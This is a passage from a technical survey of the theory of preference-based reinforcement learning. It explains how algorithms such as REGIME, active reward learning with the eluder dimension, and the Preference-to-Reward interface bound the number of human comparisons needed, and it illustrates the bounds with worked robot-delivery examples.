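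That average has to fall. Choosing a pair with squared uncertainty u multiplies the determinant of Σ by 1 + u. However, the features are bounded, so the determinant can grow by a factor of at most (1 + N/(Hd))^(Hd) over all N rounds. The condition on λ keeps u at or below 1, where u ≤ 2 log(1 + u). The squared uncertainties of all chosen pairs therefore add up to at most 2Hd·log(1 + N/(Hd)), and the design term is at most

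√(2Hd·log(1 + N/(Hd))/N).

This step, known as the elliptical potential argument, makes the guarantee possible without any knowledge of the reward, because policies can differ in only Hd directions and each chosen comparison reduces the uncertainty.

The factor κ enters through the estimation term. Maximum likelihood looks for the peak of a function of θ, and the peak is flatter where the link function is flatter. In the worst case its curvature is only 1/κ of what it would be for direct reports of the reward difference, so the same noise can move the peak κ times as far. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the square of the estimation term is at most

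κ²Hd + λHB² + H³dL²B².

The λ in the middle comes from the starting value of the design matrix. The last part arises because REGIME plans with average features, while people see individual trajectories. For example, a corridor trip that ends at the stuck door has features (0, 0), far from the average of (0.9, 0). Pacchiano and colleagues had already proved the inequality that bounds the effect of this difference.

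Requiring the product of the two terms to be at most ε gives the number of comparisons. Zhan and colleagues first replace the sum above with a larger but simpler product, κ²B²L²λH³d, which is why κ² is multiplied by H⁵ in their theorem. Keeping the sum would give a smaller count, of order (κ²H²d² + H⁴d²B²L²)/ε².

### Why the transition model needs no answers

REGIME uses its transition model only to compute the average features φ̂(π). The model's prediction errors accumulate from step to step, so by step h the predicted distribution over states is off by at most hε′. For every policy and every list of weights within the bound B, the predicted value over the whole episode is then off by an amount of order BLH²ε′. The model is therefore accurate enough for whatever reward the person turns out to have, and the agent can reach this accuracy through episodes alone.

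The theorem requires a smaller ε′ than this argument does, by a factor of about √(Hd log N), because the errors also enter the design matrix, once for every pair. Exploring a table of states to accuracy ε′ takes on the order of S²A/ε′² episodes, ignoring factors of H, and with ε′ proportional to ε/√d this becomes S²Ad/ε². The number of episodes therefore depends on the reward's feature dimension d as well as on S and A, while the number of comparisons doesn't depend on S or A.

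### The same task with the coupled loop

For unknown transitions, Pacchiano and colleagues bound the regret of their coupled loop over T rounds by an expression of order

κd√T + H²√(SAdT) + H^(3/2)·S√(AdT).

If we convert this into a guarantee for a single policy, as described earlier, and leave out H, we get (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² rounds, each with one pair of trajectories and one comparison. Zhan and colleagues show that the number of trajectory pairs REGIME needs is on the same order, but it needs only κ²d²/ε² comparisons.

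This example uses an environment with 1,000 states, 10 actions and 20 features, a target of ε = 0.1, and reward differences of at most 1, so κ is about 5.1. The counts below omit constants, logarithms and the remaining factors.

| Method | Trajectory pairs | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Coupled loop | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| REGIME | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 10⁶ |

If a comparison takes ten seconds, the coupled loop requires about 56 million hours of human work and REGIME about 2,800. A hundred annotators could finish REGIME's batch in 28 hours each.

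A million comparisons is still more than 30 times the amount of human feedback behind InstructGPT, and it omits large factors. With H = 10 and B = L = 1, the factor H⁵ in the theorem raises the million to 10¹¹. The smaller count from the unsimplified proof is about 5 × 10⁸. The coupled bound also contains powers of H, and both bounds describe the worst case, so neither method necessarily needs this many answers. The bounds are more useful for seeing how the two methods scale.

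Dividing one count by the other shows that the coupled loop asks

1 + S²A/(κ²d)

times as many questions, or about 19,000 times as many in this example. The target ε has cancelled out. Halving ε quadruples the comparisons in both designs, so REGIME saves questions about states and actions but does not make accuracy any cheaper.

The saving nearly disappears when reward differences can be large. If they can reach 10, κ is about 22,000 and κ²d² is far larger than S²Ad. Nearly all the comparisons then go into learning the reward, and REGIME saves only about 0.1 percent of them. When the reward is an arbitrary table with one feature for each state and action, d is SA = 10,000. REGIME then needs about 40 times fewer comparisons than the coupled loop, but that is still 2.6 × 10¹¹. The methods of Xu and colleagues scale better for such rewards because their comparisons grow in proportion to SA instead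 of its square, provided that people's preferences satisfy their stricter assumptions.

### Environments with linear transitions

A model that predicts the probability of every next state is hard to learn when there are too many states to list. Zhan and colleagues note that existing methods for learning such models do not carry over well to linear Markov decision processes. Applying them directly can make the number of samples needed depend on the number of states again.

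The variant REGIME-lin does not need the transition model. REGIME needs the model only to compute the average features, and each average feature is the value of a policy under an artificial reward. For example, the artificial reward for the third feature at step 5 equals that feature at step 5 and is zero at every other step. REGIME-lin therefore estimates φ(π) by solving Hd ordinary policy evaluation problems with least squares. All of them use the same K exploratory episodes, which the agent collects by treating its own uncertainty as a reward, as in the method of Wang, Du and colleagues. REGIME-lin chooses policy pairs, collects the batch of comparisons and fits the weights in the same way as REGIME.

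The number of comparisons has the same bound as in REGIME, of order κ²d²/ε² without the other factors. The number of exploratory episodes is of order

H⁹B²L⁴d⁵ log M/ε²,

where M is the number of policies needed to approximate every policy in the chosen class. One suitable class picks each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of a linear function of its features. It contains a policy within ε of the best, and log M is of order H²d up to logarithms. The total is then about H¹¹d⁶/ε², regardless of how many states there are. This is more than the method of Wang, Du and colleagues needs, because REGIME-lin must estimate all Hd average features for every policy in the class, accurately enough that the errors do not add up.

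Neither count contains S, but the number of comparisons still depends somewhat on the environment, because the same d features describe both the transitions and the reward in a linear decision process. Two weights are enough to describe the person's preferences about arrivals and lounges, but the transitions of a building with a thousand doors need many more features, and REGIME-lin uses enough comparisons to learn a weight for each one. A designer who knows in advance which features matter to the person could restrict the search for pairs to those features, and would then need only enough comparisons to learn their weights.

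### Comparing actions instead of trajectories

κ is very large for long tasks with rewards along the way. If the robot makes ten deliveries in a shift and each is worth up to 1 point, the totals for two shifts can differ by 10 points, and κ is again about 22,000.

In a third version, REGIME-action, people compare two actions in the same state. The theory assumes that they judge an action by its advantage A*(s, a), which is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, minus the value of acting optimally from the start. The best action has an advantage of 0 and every worse action has a negative one. The person prefers action a¹ to action a⁰ with probability

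σ(A*(s, a¹) − A*(s, a⁰)).

In the kitchen, the corridor door has an advantage of 0 and the lounge door has an advantage of −0.3, so the person picks the corridor door with probability σ(0.3), or about 57 percent.

REGIME-action assumes that the advantage is linear in known features and builds a separate design matrix for each step h. It chooses pairs of policies whose actions at step h differ most in the feature directions that earlier pairs have tested least, averaged over the states that the first policy reaches. It then runs the first policy up to step h, draws one action from each policy there, and records the state and both actions. After people have compared all the recorded pairs of actions, the algorithm fits the weights and returns the policy that takes the action with the highest estimated advantage in every state. It needs no further planning because the advantage already includes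 an action's effect on later rewards. Zhan and colleagues prove their theorem for known transitions and propose handling unknown ones as in REGIME.

The theorem requires on the order of κ_adv²B²L⁴H²d²/ε² comparisons for each step, and H times as many in total. κ_adv replaces κ and depends only on the largest loss that a single action can cause. If a wrong door makes the robot miss at most one of its ten deliveries, κ_adv is about 5.1, and κ_adv² is about 19 million times smaller than κ². But if one wrong action can disable the robot for the whole shift, the largest loss is close to 10, and replacing κ with κ_adv barely reduces the number of comparisons. Zhan and colleagues expect large losses to be uncommon, since they occur only where even the best policy cannot recover from a mistake.

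These savings depend on whether people can judge an action by its long-run advantage. A person can compare two finished trips by deciding which she likes better, but to compare two doors she also has to know how often each one opens and what the robot should do behind it. If she wrongly believes that the corridor door sticks half the time, she will value the corridor at 0.5 and the lounge at 0.6, so she will usually choose the wrong door, and asking her more often will not help. The robot may have measured the door's reliability during exploration, but REGIME-action does not use this to correct her answer. A driving instructor can probably tell which of two manoeuvres is better without watching the rest of the trip, but someone who has never seen the robot at work cannot judge its actions this way.

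PPS and PEPS, the methods of Xu and colleagues, also have a person compare actions, but they show the person what happened after each one. REGIME-action doesn't record what happens after the actions, so the person must judge them entirely by what they expect to follow.

The linear model is also a stronger assumption here. An advantage depends on the transitions as well as the reward, so arrivals and lounge steps are not enough to describe the advantages of a thousand doors. Switching to actions can therefore reduce κ but increase d, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of each.

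### Searching for the pair of policies

Step 3 of REGIME is hard to compute. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, there are 10^1,000 ways to assign an action to every state at a single step, so no program can try all pairs of policies. The usual solution is dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step, but it requires an objective that is a sum over steps. The uncertainty √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x) is not such a sum, because squaring multiplies together features from different steps and from both policies. Wu and Sun consider this one of the main reasons algorithms of this type are impractical even for small tables of states.

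Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that the search takes most of REGIME's computing time and suggest doing it by gradient ascent, which improves a pair of policies in small steps. Gradient ascent can get stuck at a pair that is better than its neighbours but far from the best, but the theorem assumes that REGIME finds the best pair in every round.

The proof still holds if the search is approximate. If every chosen pair has at least a fraction c of the largest possible uncertainty, the design term grows by a factor of at most 1/c, which more data can offset. A crude approximation is easy to compute. For any fixed list of weights, dynamic programming finds the policies with the highest and lowest values, which differ most in that direction. Doing this for each of the Hd principal axes of the design matrix and keeping the most uncertain pair guarantees c = 1/√(Hd). This gives an efficient version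 of REGIME for small environments, but the bounds on human comparisons and exploratory episodes grow by a factor of Hd, or 200 with 10 steps and 20 features.

Wu and Sun also object that such methods must keep track of all policies that might still be optimal. This is a difficulty for the coupled loop but not for REGIME, which never rules out a policy and searches the same class in every round. Wu and Sun's algorithm avoids searching over pairs by adding random noise to the estimated reward and planning with the noisy reward.

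### Asking without knowing which policies are good

REGIME wastes questions because it chooses every comparison before seeing any answers, so it can't use them to rule out policies. In the cup example, three of the first four pairs involve staying in the kitchen. A modest number of answers would show that any delivery is better than none, and after that only the choice between corridor and lounge would matter. The coupled loop uses this information by picking its pairs only from policies that could still be the best.

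Experiments suggest that the waste can be substantial. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Hu, Li and colleagues found that questions chosen to improve the reward model as a whole do not necessarily improve the policy. They instead chose questions about behaviour close to that of the current policy, and trained the policy more often on recently labelled behaviour. This method needed much less feedback in two collections of simulated control tasks. They did not test REGIME, but it is also designed to improve the reward estimate everywhere, by searching for the largest uncertainty across all policies.

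The worst-case bounds do not reflect this advantage, since the term κ²d²/ε² appears in the bounds for both designs. The difference could be greatest when people's answers depend strongly on differences in reward. REGIME tends to choose pairs with large differences in features, and these often differ greatly in reward too, which makes the answer predictable. If all rewards in the example were ten times as large, the lounge trip would beat staying by 6 points, and a successful corridor trip would beat the lounge trip by 4. The link function is about seven times flatter at 6 than at 4, but the design matrix does not include this slope. REGIME cannot correct for this because the rewards are unknown when it chooses the comparisons.

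REGIME also submits every pair it records for labelling, although many of the comparisons are uninformative. For example, when the corridor door sticks, the trip has the same features as staying in the kitchen, so the person is equally likely to choose either one. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also point out that labelling all pairs includes many uninformative comparisons.

In return, one set of recorded trajectories can serve many rewards, as Zhan and colleagues emphasize, as long as all the rewards are linear in the same features. If fifty offices use the same kind of robot and each has its own view of the lounge, REGIME can collect its 2 × 10¹⁰ trajectory pairs once and then use a million comparisons from each office. The coupled loop would start again for every office and need 10¹² pairs in total. REGIME's lack of focus is an advantage here, because questions tailored to one office's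 favourite policies would be less useful to the next. A robot that serves a single person gets no such benefit to make up for the wasted questions.

### Known features

REGIME and its variants all require someone to supply the features of the reward before they choose the first pair. The transition features are not always needed. In low-rank decision processes, where a short list of features determines the transitions, exploration algorithms can learn a suitable model without being given that list. If the person also minds spilled coffee and no reward feature records spills, the fitted reward cannot express this, and REGIME does not select trips for their differences in spills. More comparisons would not fix the problem. Zhan and colleagues concede that their analysis does not cover every kind of reward, but they defend linear rewards as a reasonable starting point for theory.

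The coupled loop of Pacchiano and colleagues also relies on this assumption, but REGIME relies on it more because it chooses every comparison in advance. With fixed features, the design matrix shows which directions remain untested, regardless of how people answer. A neural network that learns its features from the answers has no such matrix at the planning stage, so choosing informative comparisons for it requires a different measure of uncertainty.

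## The eluder dimension and choosing questions from a pool

When the reward is not linear in known features, an algorithm can measure its uncertainty about a new question by comparing all the reward functions that fit the answers so far and finding the two that differ most on that question. If these two nearly agree, the person's answer would add little. The number of questions worth asking depends on how long the algorithm can keep finding ones on which well-fitting functions disagree.

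Russo and Van Roy (2013) proposed a measure of this length in *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration*. They describe a politician who wants to hide her position from reporters but has to tell them something new each time she speaks. The eluder dimension is roughly the number of statements she can make before her position becomes clear.

### When earlier answers settle a new one

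Let F be a class of functions, for example all the reward functions that a designer considers possible. An input x is ε-dependent on earlier inputs x₁, …, xₙ if any two functions f and g in F that satisfy

√((f(x₁) − g(x₁))² + … + (f(xₙ) − g(xₙ))²) ≤ ε

also satisfy |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε. Approximate knowledge of the function on the earlier inputs then gives approximate knowledge at x. Otherwise, x is ε-independent of the earlier inputs. The eluder dimension dim(F, ε) is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, every input is ε′-independent of the ones before it. This generalizes the dimension of a vector space, which is the length of the longest sequence of vectors that are each linearly independent of their predecessors.

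Suppose the person waiting for the cup cares only about spilled coffee. The reward is −θx, where x is the fraction of the cup spilled and θ is an unknown weight between 0 and 1. Take ε = 0.1. If two candidate weights differ by δ, their rewards for a spill x differ by δx. A spill x is therefore independent of the earlier ones if some δ keeps the combined difference on those spills at or below 0.1 while δx is above 0.1. This is possible exactly when x is above 0.1 and also above the square root of the sum of the squared earlier spills. The sequence

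0.11, 0.12, 0.17, 0.24, 0.34, 0.48, 0.68, 0.97

meets this condition at every place. After the last spill the square root is 1.36, and no spill can be larger than 1, so the sequence ends. No other sequence is longer, because each new spill more than doubles the sum of squares. The eluder dimension is therefore 8, although the class has only one unknown weight.

The sequence is this long only because it starts with the least informative spills. If the first question is about a full cup, every later spill depends on it. The eluder dimension describes the worst order in which an algorithm could receive its inputs. Russo and Van Roy show that for linear functions with d weights, the eluder dimension is at most of order d·log(1/ε).

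### The counting lemma

Suppose an algorithm asks about x₁, x₂, … in turn and receives noisy reports of the true function's values. After each answer, it fits a function f̂ by least squares and keeps a confidence set of all functions f in F with

Σ (f(xᵢ) − f̂(xᵢ))² ≤ β².

It chooses β² large enough that the true function almost certainly stays in the set. The width of the set at x is the largest difference between two of its functions there. Russo and Van Roy prove that the width at the next question can exceed ε at most

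(4β²/ε² + 1)·dim(F, ε)

times. The proof sorts these wide questions into bins.

1. If the width at a question x exceeds ε, two functions in the confidence set differ by more than ε at x.
2. If x is ε-dependent on a group of earlier questions, the squared differences of these two functions over that group must add up to more than ε². Otherwise, dependence would force the functions to agree at x to within ε.
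3. If x is ε-dependent on K separate groups, the squared differences therefore add up to more than Kε². But both functions are within β of f̂ on the earlier questions, so they are within 2β of each other, and the sum is at most 4β². This means that K must be smaller than 4β²/ε².
4. Now take K empty bins and go through the wide questions in order. Put each one into a bin if it is ε-independent of that bin's contents. Every bin then holds a sequence of the kind that the eluder dimension measures, so it has room for at most dim(F, ε) questions.
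5. If there are more than K·dim(F, ε) wide questions, one of them must depend on all K bins. Step 3 rules this out when K is at least 4β²/ε². The smallest such whole number is below 4β²/ε² + 1, which gives the bound.

With an eluder dimension of 20, β² = 50 and ε = 0.5, the bound is 801 × 20 = 16,020 questions. An algorithm that asks only where the width exceeds 0.5 will ask at most this many, whether it runs for a hundred thousand episodes or a billion. The environment's transitions do not appear in the bound. Wang and colleagues' interface relies on the same bound while the agent is still learning.

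The radius also depends on the class, because β² must be of the order of the logarithm of the covering number to keep the true function in the set. The covering number is the number of functions needed to approximate every function in F. The radius also grows slowly with the number of answers. For a linear class, both β² and the eluder dimension are of order d up to logarithms, so the number of questions is of order d²/ε². REGIME has the same dependence on d and ε, and uses an elliptical potential argument in place of the counting lemma.

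### Measuring differences between rewards

The lemma assumes that people report the function's value at x, plus noise. In a comparison, the probability of each answer depends on r(τ₁) − r(τ₀), so the input x is a pair of trajectories and the function is this difference. The reward-difference class contains one such function for every candidate reward r.

Applying the lemma to the rewards themselves would make an algorithm ask questions forever, because comparisons cannot reveal a constant offset. If r and r + 5 are both in the class, they differ by 5 on every trajectory, and no number of answers can reduce that width. The reward-difference class avoids this problem because r and r + 5 correspond to the same function in it.

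For linear rewards, this change costs little, since the difference of two rewards is linear in the difference of the features. Other classes may become harder to learn. Wang and colleagues compare every trajectory with one fixed reference trajectory, whose unknown reward then acts as a constant. They therefore measure the class of all functions r + c, where c lies between −H and 0. If the original class R has eluder dimension dim(R, ε), they prove that the enlarged class has dimension at most of order

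H·dim(R, ε/2)^1.5/ε.

With a dimension of 20, H = 10 and ε = 0.5, this upper bound is about 1,800. The true value can be lower, and for linear rewards it is of order d up to logarithmic factors. But for a general class, a small eluder dimension for the rewards does not guarantee an equally small one for their differences.

### Which rewards have a small eluder dimension

The definition used so far is the ℓ2 version, which measures disagreement on earlier inputs by the root of the sum of squares. The ℓ1 version uses the sum of absolute differences. This sum is never smaller than the root of the sum of squares, so fewer pairs of functions count as agreeing on earlier inputs, and fewer new inputs can surprise the learner. The ℓ1 dimension is therefore never larger than the ℓ2 dimension. In the coffee example, each spill must now exceed the sum of the earlier ones, and the longest sequence (0.11,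 0.12, 0.24, 0.48, 0.96) has five spills instead of eight. Wu and Sun assume a small ℓ1 dimension in their algorithm for nonlinear rewards because more function classes satisfy this condition than the ℓ2 one.

Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, examined which classes have a small ℓ2 dimension. The table gives their main results and bounds they restate from earlier work. Inputs have length at most 1, weight vectors have length at most R, and the table omits constant factors except in the last two rows.

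| Class of functions | Eluder dimension |
|---|---|
| Any functions on n inputs | at most n |
| Linear functions with d weights | d·log(R/ε) |
| Increasing function of a linear one, with slope between μ and L | at most d·(L/μ)²·log(RL/ε) |
| Parities of d bits | at most d |
| One ReLU unit with d inputs | at least (R/4ε)^(d/2) |

Polynomials of bounded degree can be treated as linear functions because they are linear in products of the inputs. A quadratic reward in 10 variables has 66 such products, counting the constant, so it behaves like a linear reward with 66 weights.

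The eluder dimension can be small even for rewards that are far from linear, such as parities. A parity function depends only on whether an odd or even number of switches in a chosen subset are on. Writing every parity of 40 switches as an increasing function of a linear one would require more than a million features. The eluder dimension of these parities is still at most 40, because each answer about one setting of the switches gives a linear equation modulo 2, and at most 40 such equations can be independent.

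Other classes look simple but have a very large eluder dimension. Suppose exactly one of n rooms is worth visiting, and the person can say whether any given room is the right one. Russo and Van Roy use an equivalent example to show how the eluder dimension differs from the VC dimension, the standard measure of how hard it is to learn to predict labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that can receive every combination of labels. Here it is 1, because two rooms can never both be the right one. Prediction is also easy, since a learner that always predicts "no" is wrong about only one room. But finding the right room can take about n questions, because each "no" rules out only one room, and the eluder dimension is n.

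A ReLU unit, the basic component of many neural networks, computes a linear function of its inputs and replaces negative results with zero. It can hide a reward in the same way. Li and colleagues place many points on a sphere, far enough apart that for each point some ReLU function is positive there and zero at all the others. Asking about one point then reveals nothing about whether the reward is at another. With d = 20, R = 1 and ε = 0.025, the dimension is at least 10¹⁰, so the counting lemma gives no useful guarantee for a reward model built from such units.

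This does not prove that learning such a reward takes 10¹⁰ questions. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) calls the dimension overly pessimistic for the ReLU class and shows that a different algorithm does better. The dimension also covers every possible input, while an algorithm that chooses from recorded trajectories uses only the inputs in its collection. A neural network can therefore learn a reward from far fewer answers than the lemma suggests, but the lemma does not tell us how many.

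### A question in every round

In *Human-in-the-loop*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022) applied the eluder dimension to comparisons of trajectories without assuming that a reward exists. They assume only that some function in their class gives the probability that the person prefers the first trajectory in a pair to the second, and that the probabilities for the two orders add up to 1. Preferences can therefore be circular. The goal is a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy, and Wang and colleagues point out that such a policy always exists if policies may randomize.

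Their algorithm, PbOP, follows the coupled loop of Pacchiano and colleagues, but it measures uncertainty about both preferences and transitions by the width of confidence sets. When the preferences are linear with d_T weights and the transitions are linear with d_P weights, the regret over K rounds is of order

d_P·√(HK) + d_T·√K,

up to logarithms, where the loss in a round is how far the policies fall short of an even chance against the best one. No algorithm can improve on this except by a factor of about √H in the term for the transitions.

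Reaching an average loss of ε therefore takes about (d_P²H + d_T²)/ε² rounds, with one comparison in each. If the transitions need 1,000 weights, the preferences need 20 and H is 10, the transitions contribute 25,000 times as much to this number as the preferences do. The counting lemma shows that most of these comparisons are unnecessary for learning the preferences. The width of the confidence set for preferences can exceed ε in only about d_T²/ε² rounds, and in the others PbOP collects a comparison whose outcome it can already predict to within ε.

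Chen, Zhong and colleagues also consider running n policies per round and comparing every pair of trajectories. For the same number of trajectories, this reduces the preference term of the regret by a factor of about √n. This approach suits robots whose trips are expensive to run, but it requires more human comparisons. Ten trajectories give 45 pairs, or 4.5 comparisons per trajectory, compared with 0.5 in the ordinary loop.

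The eluder dimension also depends on the link function when it is defined for preference probabilities instead of reward differences. For the logistic sigmoid, the largest slope is 1/4 and the smallest is 1/κ, so the factor (L/μ)² in the table equals (κ/4)². This factor is about 1.6 when reward differences are at most 1 and about 30 million when they can reach 10. Li and colleagues did not know whether the factor was necessary, and *Eluder dimension* (2026) has since proved a lower bound for a related ℓ1 version.

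Mao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Hardness of PbRL*, prove regret of order √T over T rounds for broad classes of functions. They use a new complexity measure, the Dual Episodic Eluder Dimension, which takes into account that each answer concerns whole trajectories and that it compares two of them. In a linear Markov decision process, this dimension is of order dH, and the regret is of order

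dH·√T·max(H^(3/2), 1/c),

up to logarithms, where c is a constant that depends on the problem. The authors conclude that preferences are not fundamentally less efficient than numerical rewards. However, their abstract states a bound on regret and no separate count of comparisons, and low regret is compatible with a question in every round.

### Choosing all the questions from a recorded pool

*Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2023) uses the eluder dimension to choose questions after exploration has ended. Each question asks a person to label the action in a single state-action pair z as good or bad, rather than to compare trajectories. The labels are noisy, and the person calls z good with probability f*(z), where f* belongs to a known class F. The action is truly good, with reward 1, if this probability is above one half, and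 otherwise it is bad, with reward 0.

1. The agent explores without a reward, as in the method of Wang, Du and colleagues, and records K episodes. The states and actions recorded at each step h form a pool.
2. For every z in the pool, the algorithm computes the largest difference |f(z) − g(z)| between two functions in F that are within a distance β of each other on the questions chosen so far.
3. It adds the z with the largest difference to its list of questions and returns to step 2 until it has N questions.
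4. A person labels everything on the list in one batch.
5. The algorithm fits a function to the labels by least squares, rounds it to the nearest member of a finite grid of functions, and sets the reward to 1 wherever the result is above one half.
6. It computes a policy from this reward and the recorded transitions.

Step 2 needs no labels because it compares the functions with each other, not with a fit to the answers. For linear functions, the difference between them is essentially the uncertainty that REGIME computes from its design matrix, so the procedure extends the same planning to nonlinear classes. But it is harder to carry out, because finding the two functions that differ most can be a difficult optimization problem when F contains neural networks.

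The counting lemma bounds how long the list needs to be. The algorithm always picks the pair in the pool with the widest disagreement, and this width cannot grow as the list gets longer. So if the widest disagreement still exceeds some value w, every earlier pick exceeded w too, and the lemma limits how often that can happen. Since β here bounds the distance between the two functions themselves, the factor 4 drops out, and after about (β²/w² + 1)·dim picks no pair in the pool has a width above w.

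To obtain exact rewards, Kong and Yang assume a margin Δ. For every state and action, the probability f*(z) must differ from one half by more than Δ. With w = Δ/2, the fitted function is within Δ/2 of f* everywhere in the pool, and rounding adds at most another Δ/2. The result is therefore on the same side of one half as f*, so the algorithm recovers the correct reward for every pair in the pool. Here dim stands for the larger of the eluder dimension and a similar measure based on the covering number, both without their logarithms. Since β² is of order dim, the total number of labels over H steps is of order

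H·dim²/Δ²,

up to logarithms. It contains neither ε nor any measure of the transitions. Once the rewards in the pool are exact, a more accurate policy needs only more exploration. If the person is right at least 80 percent of the time, Δ is 0.3, and with dim = 20 and H = 10 the formula gives about 44,000 labels. At 55 percent, it gives 1.6 million.

The algorithm may put the same state and action on the list many times, and the analysis treats every label as an independent random draw. A person who misjudges an action because she misunderstands it will probably misjudge it again, and the guarantee doesn't cover such repeated errors. If Δ is unknown, the algorithm tries 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on until the fitted values lie far enough from one half. This search adds only a logarithmic factor to the count but may require several batches.

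Fixing the list in advance can require many more questions than choosing each one after seeing the previous answers. Suppose the person accepts spills up to an unknown limit, the pool contains 1,000 different spills, and her labels are always right. A learner that adapts its questions can find the limit in 10 by halving the remaining range each time. A fixed list has to include all 1,000 spills, because if any one is missing, two possible limits would produce the same answers. The eluder dimension of this class is 1,000, while its star number is 2. Li and colleagues contrast the eluder dimension with the star number, a related measure that describes how many labels a learner needs if it can adapt its choices from a pool.

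### Whether the margin can hold for comparisons

The margin condition excludes borderline actions, which is plausible when the person judges whether a robot has completed a backflip, as in Kong and Yang's example. It cannot hold for all comparisons of trajectories. Two trips through the lounge with the same features have equal rewards, so the person picks each with probability one half, which violates the condition for every Δ. Exploration will usually record many such ties.

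Leaving out exact ties does not help much. Under the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, a margin of Δ means that any two different rewards must be more than

log((1/2 + Δ)/(1/2 − Δ))

apart. For Δ = 0.05, this is about 0.2, so rewards between 0 and 1 could take at most five different values. For Δ = 0.3, it is about 1.39, and no two of these rewards could differ at all.

Near-ties also matter less in comparisons than in Kong and Yang's model. If two policies are almost equally good, choosing the worse one loses almost nothing. But with good and bad labels, an action that the person approves of 51 percent of the time is worth 1, and one she approves of 49 percent of the time is worth 0. A tiny error in the estimated probability can therefore lose a whole point of reward, and the margin prevents this. An algorithm for comparisons can work without the margin, but it must then estimate reward differences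 to an accuracy that depends on ε, and the number of questions again grows like 1/ε².

The number of comparisons needed might still not depend on ε if the rewards lie on a known grid. For example, if every shift's reward is a whole number of deliveries, an algorithm that estimates each difference in reward with an error below one half can round it to the exact value, including zero for a tie. Kong and Yang similarly extend their method to evenly spaced ratings such as bad, average and good, provided that the mean answer stays away from the boundaries between ratings.

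Labels are also stronger feedback than comparisons. Chen, Zhong and colleagues show how to turn labels for two trajectories into a comparison by preferring the one with the good label and tossing a coin if the labels agree. If the chances of a good label are p₁ and p₂, the first trajectory wins with probability (1 + p₁ − p₂)/2. Comparisons cannot replace labels in the same way, because their outcomes depend only on the difference p₁ − p₂ and so cannot distinguish two good trajectories from two bad ones.

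Kong and Yang also study a weaker condition, under which borderline actions may exist but no policy meets them often. The probability that a policy meets an action with f* within t of one half must be below c·t^α, for constants c and α with α at most 1. The proof then uses a margin that shrinks as the number of episodes K grows. For a table of states and actions, the number of labels becomes

H·dim²·(H⁸S²A²/ε⁴ + H⁶S⁴A²/ε²)^(1/α),

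up to logarithms. Both ε and the size of the environment have returned. Even for α = 1, the bound is more than the square of the number of episodes, so it would be larger than the cost of labelling every recorded action once. The small count of the main theorem thus depends on having a fixed margin.

### Complex rewards also need more episodes

The labels determine the reward only for pairs in the pool, but the final policy may visit others. In the tabular case, Kong and Yang handle unvisited pairs by giving them the highest possible value during planning. Their algorithm needs about H⁴SA/ε² + H³S²A/ε episodes, regardless of the reward class.

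In a linear Markov decision process with d features, the learned reward has to generalize to states that the agent has never seen. Kong and Yang assume that all features are nonnegative, which lets them treat the environment as if each action led to one of d hidden states. The algorithm also replaces the recorded actions in the pool with random ones, so that the labels test every action. It then needs on the order of

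A²d⁵·dim³·H⁴/ε²

episodes. One factor of dim comes from planning, because the analysis must cover every reward in the class. The other two come from errors outside the pool. The error rate in a hidden state falls like dim divided by the number of visits, and the analysis squares it to obtain the number of episodes.

Doubling dim therefore multiplies the number of labels by four and the number of episodes by eight. The number of labels no longer depends on the transitions, but the number of episodes still depends on the reward. The episode bound is large even for small problems. With d = dim = 20, its factor d⁵·dim³ is about 2.6 × 10¹⁰, while the corresponding factor for the reward-free method of Wagenmaker and colleagues is d² = 400.

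In return, the recorded episodes can serve many tasks, as they can with REGIME. For a fixed class F and margin, even the list of questions is the same for every person, since the algorithm chooses it without seeing any labels. The method also works with a dataset somebody else collected, with the same bound on the number of labels. The quality of the policy then depends on how well the data cover the states that the best policy visits.

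### The simulation

Kong and Yang tested the method on a small random task with two steps, 20 states, ten actions at the first step and three at the second. The probability of a good label was linear in five features. They fixed exploration at 2,000 environment steps in advance, removed states that violated the margin, and averaged the results over 100 trials. They compared the method with the same procedure using questions drawn uniformly from the pool.

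With a margin of Δ = 0.05, the method needed about 70 labels to find a 0.02-optimal policy, while choosing questions uniformly took about 200. The method needed about 150 labels to find a 0.01-optimal policy, far fewer than the 2,000 environment steps. The margin affected the error as much as the theory suggests. With 100 labels, the average error was 0.05 for Δ = 0.02, 0.02 for Δ = 0.05, and 0.005 for Δ = 0.1.

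The threefold reduction in labels compared with uniform questions is the more informative result, because both methods chose from the same data. The ratio of 150 labels to 2,000 steps depends partly on the researchers' choice of 2,000, and they did not test whether fewer steps would have been enough. The task is also tiny. Every episode starts in the same state, so there are at most 10 + 20 × 3 = 70 different state-action pairs, about the same as the number of labels used to learn the 0.02-optimal policy.

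The theoretical count for this task, with dim = 5 and without constants or logarithms, is 2 × 25/0.0025 = 20,000 labels, more than 100 times what the method needed for a 0.01-optimal policy. With so few labels, halving the error from 0.02 to 0.01 still took about twice as many. The number of labels needed stops depending on ε, as in the theorem, only once there are enough to settle every pair in the pool.

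## Asking only when plausible rewards disagree

Kong and Yang's algorithm picks its questions after exploration has ended. An agent that is still learning can apply a similar test to each new trajectory and ask a person about it only when the reward functions that fit earlier answers disagree.

### A substitute for the reward signal

Wang and colleagues build this test into a program, the Preference-to-Reward interface (P2R). An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, the learner, runs in the environment and sends P2R each trajectory whose reward it needs. P2R returns a number, which the learner treats as the reward. Before learning starts, a random policy generates one reference trajectory τ₀. P2R then handles each trajectory τ as follows.

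1. If it has labelled τ before, it returns the same label.
2. Otherwise, it searches the confidence set for the two reward functions that differ most about r(τ) − r(τ₀). If they differ by less than 2ε₀, it takes any function in the set and returns that function's value for the difference.
3. If they differ by more, people compare τ with τ₀ m times. P2R returns the reward difference that would produce the observed share of wins under the link function.
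4. After such a comparison, it removes every reward function whose squared errors on all labels obtained from people add up to more than ε₀²/4.

The labels measure rewards relative to τ₀, which does not change the ranking of policies.

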